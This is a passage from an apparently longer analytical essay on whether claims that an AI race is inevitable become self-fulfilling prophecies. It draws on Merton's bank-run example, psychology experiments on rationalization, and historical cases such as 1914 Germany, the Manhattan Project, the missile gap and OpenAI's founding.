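AI Now's narrower complaint is that talk of AGI adds "a veneer of inevitability" by suggesting that if one company doesn't build it, another will. Governments can then neglect the harm done by existing systems while they give the companies money and light regulation. AGI can also become a reason to put everything else aside. Schmidt, for example, argued that people aren't set up to solve climate change together, so it makes sense to build data centres and hope that AI will solve it.

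AI Now also blames the people who warn about extinction. It argues that by describing AI as all-powerful, they attract attention and investment to the industry and strengthen the case for keeping AI away from China. The history of the export controls gives this some support, since one official involved, Jason Matheny, had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford. But if AI might kill everyone, people have to be able to say so, even if that might make the industry look impressive.

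AI Now's case also rested partly on doubts that AGI was near. It cited a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, and it dismissed the FrontierMath problems as a narrow test. AI systems have since solved nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems. The test may still be narrow, but critics who rely on AI being weak have to keep revising their argument. AI Now's point about neglect doesn't depend on AGI being far off, because a government that expects AGI in three years still has to deal with a faulty benefits system this year.

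### When the speaker has something to gain

Transformer grants that some people who talk about a race are true believers, while others want contracts, looser rules or returns on their investments. The same person can have both motives. Soon after Leopold Aschenbrenner published his case for beating China to superintelligence, he started a fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, perhaps because he believed his own argument. The fund now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

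Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises the question of Amodei's motives. He agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, and he writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes what companies can profit from. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but he objects to letting the industry police itself.

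In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi argues that Amodei's strategy makes sense only if careful work can reduce the risk from superintelligence to an acceptable level, so Amodei has to believe that it can. Amodei says that Anthropic pulls other companies into a "race to the top" on safety, and that this works best from the lead. But to stay in the lead, Anthropic also has to race towards superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. Amodei may have good evidence that careful work is enough, but he would find that belief very hard to give up, because his strategy depends on it.

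The accusers have interests too. Global Times belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, whose government wants the chip controls lifted. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and its article names the foundation among those whose money shaped Biden's policy. This funding makes the article more believable, because a publication has little to gain by criticising its main funder.

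A rough calculation can show how much a speaker's motive should count. Suppose a senator thinks there is an even chance that a slowdown is impossible, and she asks the head of an AI company whether it is. If it is impossible, he will say so 90% of the time. If it is possible, he will still call it impossible 60% of the time, because that suits him. When he says "impossible", her estimate should rise from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. If he says "possible", it should fall to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 20%. She learns a little from his self-serving answer and would learn much more from an answer against his interest. If he would say "impossible" whatever the facts were, she learns nothing from his answer and should stay at 50% rather than conclude that he is wrong.

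By this standard, Dally's remark about the genie is weak evidence, and Coxon's warning is stronger because he gave up his job to make it. Amodei's essay is mixed evidence. A slowdown agreed among all the leading companies would benefit whichever was ahead, as Ma and Karpf both suspect. But Anthropic promised to let in outside evaluators, who could embarrass it, whether or not its rivals did the same. Altman's agreement may be slightly stronger evidence than Amodei's proposal, because a company that is behind loses its chance to catch up if everyone slows down. But his company had just caused the Hugging Face incident and needed to look responsible.

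Motives matter less when a speaker gives reasons that other people can check, such as Wang's claim that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. If he meant all spending, he was far off, because Stanford's AI Index put private AI investment in 2023 at about $67 billion in the United States and under $8 billion in China. He may have meant only government or military spending, which is harder to measure, but then the figure is weak evidence of which country was ahead.

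Nobody can check a company's forecast of its own behaviour in the same way. When a chief executive says that the industry won't slow down, he is partly describing his own plans, which few other people could change. A senator could reasonably ask him whether his company would stop if its main rivals did, and whether he would commit to that in writing.

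## Do claims of inevitability change what people decide?

People who hear that nobody can slow AI down may give up, try to profit or resist. A senator who hears it from enough executives may stop trying to slow AI down, an investor may buy in early, and a union leader may call a strike. People react in the same ways to other announcements about the future. When a government says a motorway will cross a valley, some residents stop objecting, others buy land near the planned junction, and a few chain themselves to trees to block the work.

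Claims that an outcome is inevitable make it more likely if people respond by giving up or hurrying, and less likely if they resist. So besides showing that these claims influence people, we need to know how the people in charge react and whether they would have made the same decision anyway.

### Merton's bank

Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, describes an invented bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads one Wednesday that it can't pay its depositors. Banks lend out most of their customers' money rather than keeping it all in the vault. As the queue of depositors grows, more people rush to withdraw their savings while they can, and by the end of Thursday the bank has failed.

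The rumour about the bank was false when it started but had become true two days later. Anyone who spread it could then point to the bank's failure as proof that they had been right from the start, and Merton called the result a "reign of error". He also gave the example of two countries that arm because they believe war between them is inevitable, and so help to bring it about. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, a 2009 handbook chapter, treats Popper's Oedipus effect as another name for the self-fulfilling prophecy.

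Merton's main example was American trade unions. White members kept black workers out because they thought of them as strikebreakers. After the First World War, thousands of unemployed black workers, shut out of the unions, took strikers' jobs. To check whether exclusion led to strikebreaking or the reverse, Merton looked at industries where unions had begun to admit black workers, and found that black strikebreakers had almost disappeared there.

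Joining the queue can be reasonable even for a depositor who knows that the rumour is false, because once enough others are withdrawing their money, anyone who waits may lose everything. Telling depositors the truth therefore doesn't help much, and Merton had little faith in educational campaigns. Deposit insurance, which the American government introduced at the start of 1934, did help. About 4,000 banks failed in 1933, and about 60 failed in 1934. Failures fell partly because the weakest banks had already gone, but also because insured depositors no longer had to care what other depositors believed. Governments in a stag hunt over AI have a similar problem, and reliable inspections could give them some of the protection that insurance gave depositors.

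Merton's idea applies only if the prophecy starts out false, or at least unsupported. If the bank had already been bankrupt, the rumour would only have made it close sooner. In the same way, talk of an AI race is self-fulfilling only if the countries wouldn't have raced without it.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

The Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente described a slower version of this process in his 1993 study *Promising Technology*. It goes roughly like this:

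1. Engineers or companies promise that a technology will do something valuable.
2. If enough people take the promise seriously, officials and investors put money into it.
3. Those who paid want results, so the engineers turn the promise into specifications and deadlines, which they now have to meet.
4. Rivals who doubt the promise feel they have to respond too, in case it comes true without them.

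Van Lente and his colleague Arie Rip later applied this to membranes, thin filters used, for example, to take salt out of water. Scientists had worked on different kinds of membrane for different purposes. Then people began to speak of "membrane technology" as a single field with a great future, the Dutch government paid for a research programme, and scientists had good reason to describe their work in those terms. The chip industry's roadmap, which turned Moore's law into a timetable, is probably the best-known case of this process.

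Expectations can attract a lot of money and effort to a technology without making it work. Fear of Japan helped to launch an American AI programme in the 1980s, for example, but the programme never produced the thinking machines it was meant to.

Belief in inevitability may also keep people from raising a question at all. Dotson (2015) argues in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities* that when determinists plan only to adapt to technology, they let it shape society, and the result then seems to confirm their belief. His example, taken from the historian Shane Hamilton, is the word "agribusiness". In mid-twentieth-century America, the word made large industrial farms sound like the next stage of history, which helped justify policies that favoured them.

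It is hard to tell how much of this resulted from calling these changes inevitable. Tractors also saved labour, and large food companies would have lobbied for help anyway. Dotson also describes another route to the same hands-off policy. Supporters of "permissionless innovation", a phrase that seems to come from Google's Vinton Cerf, want governments to allow new technology unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm. They can hold this view without thinking that anything is inevitable. So a government that leaves an industry alone may be following this principle or its donors' wishes, rather than acting on a belief that the outcome is inevitable.

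### Do people come to like what they expect?

Psychologists have tested the first part of this question, whether people like an outcome more when it seems more likely. In the week before the 2000 American presidential election, Kay, Jimenez and Jost approached 288 people at San Francisco's airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each person read one of five forecasts, supposedly from experts with an excellent record. The forecasts ranged from Al Gore winning by 51% to 43% to George W. Bush winning by the same margin. Participants then rated the desirability of each man's presidency from 1 to 9.

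*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002) reports that Republicans liked both Bush and Gore more when forecasts made them seem likelier to win. Democrats liked Gore less as his chances fell. They also liked Bush more as his chances rose, but that effect was weak enough that it could have been chance (p = .07). People who belonged to neither party didn't change their opinion of either candidate. The forecasts also told people how others were going to vote, so some of the partisans may just have been conforming.

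A second experiment avoided this problem because it was about a decision by Stanford's trustees. Kay and colleagues told 203 students that there was a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a tuition increase or cut, either very large or very small. Students found large changes, including increases, more acceptable when they were told the changes were more likely. This wasn't true of small changes, presumably because students didn't care enough about them to persuade themselves to accept them.

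This is evidence that people adjust to what they expect, but it is limited. Only about seventeen students read each of the twelve versions of the text. When a separate group rated how likely the change seemed on a nine-point scale, those who had read "20%" and "50%" gave almost the same answer (4.3 and 4.6, against 6.0 for "80%"). Expecting something bad seems to make people mind it a little less, but the students still preferred a cut to an increase at every level of likelihood.

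### Certain, or only very likely?

People don't always adjust to a restriction. A teenager who is told she can't see someone may want to see him more. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, suspected that the reaction depends on whether people can still avoid the restriction.

In one study, 76 undergraduates gave their views on lower speed limits in cities. Some read only that experts thought lower limits would be safer. Others read that the government had decided on lower limits and that these would definitely come into force. The rest read that the limits would probably come into force, but only if a majority of officials voted for them. Compared with students who read only the experts' view, those told the limits were certain liked them more, and those told they were probable liked them less, though the second difference narrowly missed the usual threshold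 for statistical significance (p = .06). Both effects appeared among students who drove often, but not among those who seldom drove.

In the second experiment, 258 Americans read about a ban on using a phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. Those who thought an American ban was certain said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them. Those who thought it was somewhat or very likely, but not certain, said that using a phone mattered more. A ban in India had neither effect. The Indian version gave the same hints about whether a ban was a good idea, so people seemed to be reacting to the prospect of losing something themselves.

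If this carries over to AI, "AI is inevitable" and "AI is very likely" could push listeners in opposite directions. A forecaster who truthfully says 90% would then provoke more opposition than one who exaggerates and says AI is inevitable. But no forecast about AI can be as certain as a law that has already passed. A voter who hears that AI is inevitable and doesn't quite believe it is like the people who still saw a way out, so the claim may simply annoy her.

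The two papers are also hard to reconcile. Kay and colleagues found that an 80% chance of a tuition increase made students more accepting of it, while Laurin and colleagues found that people became less accepting of a ban when it was very likely. Perhaps a ban feels like an attack on one's freedom and a tuition increase doesn't, but neither paper tested this. Attention may also matter. In *Response to restrictive policies*, Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013) found that people reacted favourably to a restriction when nothing drew their attention to it, or when they were too busy with something else to think about it.

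Laurin later studied real events. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) compares attitudes just before a change took effect with attitudes just after:

- San Francisco banned the sale of plastic water bottles. Laurin surveyed 29 residents the day before and 50 the following week, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, and the later group liked the ban more.
- Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. She surveyed smokers about their habits, then asked 127 of them again two days before the ban and 121 two days after it. Only those she asked after the ban changed their story, and now said that they had done less of their smoking in those places.
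- Donald Trump became president in January 2017. Among 621 Americans, those whose view of him changed after the inauguration were nearly twice as likely to have moved up as down.

The Trump study is the strongest, because Laurin followed the same people and registered her plan in advance. Even people who thought Trump had performed badly at the inauguration showed the shift. But new presidents are often popular at first, and the study measured feelings within three days of the inauguration. The size of the shift also varies by issue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court's *Roe v. Wade* decision, but that opinion moved less after the ruling on same-sex marriage.

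All three changes were already certain before they happened, yet people adjusted more once they took effect. For AI, this suggests that releasing a product does more to win people over than predicting it. Laurin concluded in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* that opinion polls overestimate how much opposition a new policy will meet. A company that releases a product before making the case for it may likewise meet less opposition than polls suggest.

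### What the surveys on AI can tell us

People can expect AI to do something and still dislike it. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asked 1,100 people what AI would do within ten years and how they felt about it, on scales where zero is neutral. "Is misused by criminals" scored 68% for likelihood and −66% for feeling, and "Supervises our private life" scored 56% and −51%. If thinking these uses inevitable made people dislike them less, the effect was too weak to make them welcome. The results don't refute Kay and colleagues, because the same people might have disliked these uses even more if they had thought them avoidable.

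Surveys on regulation mostly measure who wants it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults to examine how trust and perceived risk predict support for slowing AI down. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covered seven countries and found more support for regulation among people who thought AI was risky. Support was highest in China, Britain and the United States. If hearing about a race turned the public against regulation, we might expect support to be among the lowest in China and the United States, the two supposed rivals, but countries differ in too many ways for this comparison to prove much.

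To test this directly, researchers would tell a random half of the respondents that nobody can stop AI, or that China will win if America slows down, and then ask everyone about regulation. These surveys didn't do that, so they can't show whether such claims change anyone's mind. Even a good experiment of this kind would be about the public, but a few hundred officials and executives decide whether to race. The best evidence about people like them comes from history.

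### "The sooner the better"

On December 8, 1912, Kaiser Wilhelm II met his military chiefs in Berlin. Admiral Müller, who was present, wrote in his diary that Helmuth von Moltke, the army's chief of staff, said he considered war unavoidable, and "the sooner the better". The foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, later recalled that in the spring of 1914 Moltke said Russia would finish rearming in two or three years, and that Germany should fight while it could still win. After a Bosnian Serb shot the Austrian heir on June 28, Germany promised to support Austria against Serbia, knowing that this might mean war with Russia.

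Moltke's reasoning depends heavily on his claim that war was "unavoidable". Suppose, with invented scores, that lasting peace is worth 10 to Germany, a war in 1914 is worth 3, and a war in 1917, against a stronger Russia, is worth 0. If p is the chance that war will come by 1917 anyway, waiting is worth 10(1 − p), so fighting in 1914 is better only if p is above 70%. A general who thinks the chance of a later war is 50% should wait, while one who is sure of it should attack at once, even if they agree about everything else.

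There is good evidence against making this belief the cause of the war:

- Moltke already held it in 1912, and Germany stayed out of the Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913. Müller thought the December meeting had achieved practically nothing.
- Jagow said that he had rejected Moltke's proposal.
- On July 28, 1914, the Kaiser wrote that Serbia's answer to Austria had removed every reason for war, and two days later his chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, urged Austria to negotiate.
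- Austria and Russia made decisions of their own. Historians still argue about how to divide the blame.

Germany would probably have backed Austria in July 1914 anyway, because Austria was its only reliable ally among the great powers. But if its leaders had not believed war was inevitable, they would have had much less reason to risk fighting Russia and France at the same time. Bethmann Hollweg said in 1918 that the war had been, in a sense, preventive. He had an interest in making the decision look forced, but so did everyone else who left an account. The belief seems to have been a real cause of the war, but one that took effect only in a crisis.

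We'll never know whether Moltke was right that war was coming. His own advice helped to make sure that nobody could find out.

### Racing a bomb that Germany wasn't building

In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, mostly written by Leo Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. The warning was reasonable, because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the previous December and Germany had some of the best physicists in the world.

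In June 1942, Roosevelt approved a full-scale effort to build the bomb, and the German government decided against one. German experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the government needed the workers and materials for other weapons, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*. The article argues that better intelligence about Germany's plans could have delayed nuclear weapons and freed resources for the rest of the war, since the American project used 0.4% of GDP in 1944. But it accepts that the scientists were right to press ahead in 1942, given what they knew.

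Without the German threat, the United States would probably still have done some work on the bomb, because a British committee had concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible and might decide the war. It is much less likely that Roosevelt would have spent so much so quickly, or that so many refugees from Hitler would have joined the project.

Work on the American bomb continued after the fear of a German one had faded. In late 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos that December because his reason for coming no longer applied, but almost nobody else left. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the scientists tested the bomb in July, and the United States used it on Japan in August. By then the project had other purposes, such as ending the war with Japan, and a great deal of momentum.

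The mistaken belief had a large effect on when the project started and how big it was, but very little on whether it finished. This is a reason to doubt that an AI race would stop once each side discovered that the other wasn't racing.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik two months later. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", meaning that the Soviets were about to have far more ICBMs than they did. The forecasts look remarkable next to what followed:

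| Date | American intelligence estimate |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | The Soviets could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | They would have 140 to 200 on launchers by the middle of 1961 |
| September 1961 | They had 10 to 25 launchers in place |

The Soviet Union seems to have had four intercontinental missiles in 1961, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists takes these figures from a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, who advised on nuclear policy at the time. (Ellsberg attributes the four to the September 1961 estimate, but the declassified text gives a higher range.) Khrushchev had helped to mislead the Americans by claiming that Soviet factories turned out missiles like sausages. The article quotes the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that countries can fake progress in AI fairly easily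 too, and that rivals might then spend heavily trying to match something that doesn't exist.

According to the article, belief in a missile gap caused an unnecessary American rush to build missiles. The supposed gap certainly helped the Air Force get money from Congress, and John F. Kennedy used it in his 1960 campaign. But the timing suggests that it doesn't fully explain the buildup. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, and an intelligence estimate confirmed this in September, yet the administration still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Sputnik alone would probably have been enough to get an American ICBM programme moving quickly.

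McNamara thought a mistaken forecast was still to blame for the size of the American arsenal. He said in 1967 that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States wouldn't have needed to build so many weapons. On his account, officials stopped believing that the Soviets were ahead but still believed they soon would be. He also thought the Soviets were partly reacting to the American build-up. The Soviets did eventually take the lead in ICBMs, more than ten years later than forecast. When the two countries agreed to freeze their numbers in 1972, the Soviet Union had about 1,600 ICBMs, built or under construction, and the United States had 1,054.

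### "If it's going to happen anyway"

The founding of OpenAI provides unusually direct evidence on this question. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he told Elon Musk by email that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI that December.

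Altman thought AI might kill everyone, but believing that nobody could stop it gave him a reason to build it. He might have found another reason, since he is an ambitious investor who also expected AI to do enormous good. Still, the consequences look a lot like those at Merton's bank, which failed because depositors believed it would. OpenAI was meant to keep one company from developing advanced AI first, but the effort produced at least three more competitors. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021, and Musk started xAI in 2023, in each case partly because they didn't trust the existing laboratories to develop AI well. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google hurried to catch up.

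The effect on legislators is harder to see. One reason Senator Blumenthal gave for not pursuing a pause was that he expected none to happen. Leach suggests that assuming inevitability makes legislators' work easier, which is plausible because a senator who takes AI's arrival as given has one fewer question to settle. Rogers (2019), in *Have Strategists Drunk the “AI Race” Kool-Aid?*, had warned that the idea of a race would narrow the options governments considered. But neither Leach nor Rogers shows that anyone's vote changed.

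Politicians may also use the race to defend what they already wanted. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Cruz had opposed many business regulations unrelated to China, so he would very likely have opposed AI regulations anyway. A better test is whether the argument persuades people who weren't already inclined to agree. In 2025 Cruz backed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and its supporters argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the ban. Many senators cared more about states' rights, or about protecting children and musicians, than about the race.

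Race framing also makes some people resist harder. Rendall and colleagues cite several critics of this framing, including Mohammed Hosseini and Laura Caroli, who argued in 2026 that the United States should promote AI regulation at home and abroad instead of talking about a race with China.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

In a footnote, Merton used the term "suicidal prophecy" for a forecast that changes people's behaviour so much that it doesn't come true.

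In March 1963 President Kennedy said that fifteen, twenty or twenty-five nations might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. By the end of that decade, six countries had tested them, and a seventh, Israel, probably had some. Fear of the future Kennedy described was one reason governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. The number also stayed low because many countries never wanted the bomb and others, such as West Germany, could rely on American protection. But American officials would hardly have spent years talking allies out of building the bomb if they had thought its spread was inevitable.

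Such warnings look foolish when people heed them and prevent the harm. In the late 1990s, engineers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would fail on January 1, 2000. Governments and companies spent about $300 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong. Some people concluded that the engineers had prevented a disaster. Others concluded that the danger had been exaggerated, because countries that had spent much less, such as Italy, also had few problems. Both may be partly right, because countries that did little still benefited from the software that American companies had fixed.

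Kennedy and the engineers assumed that people could do something about the danger they described, while Moltke assumed that they couldn't. People who worry about AI differ in the same way. Altman in 2015 and Stuart Russell in 2023 both thought that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Altman, who was almost certain that nobody could stop it, started a laboratory, while Russell signed the letter in favor of a pause.
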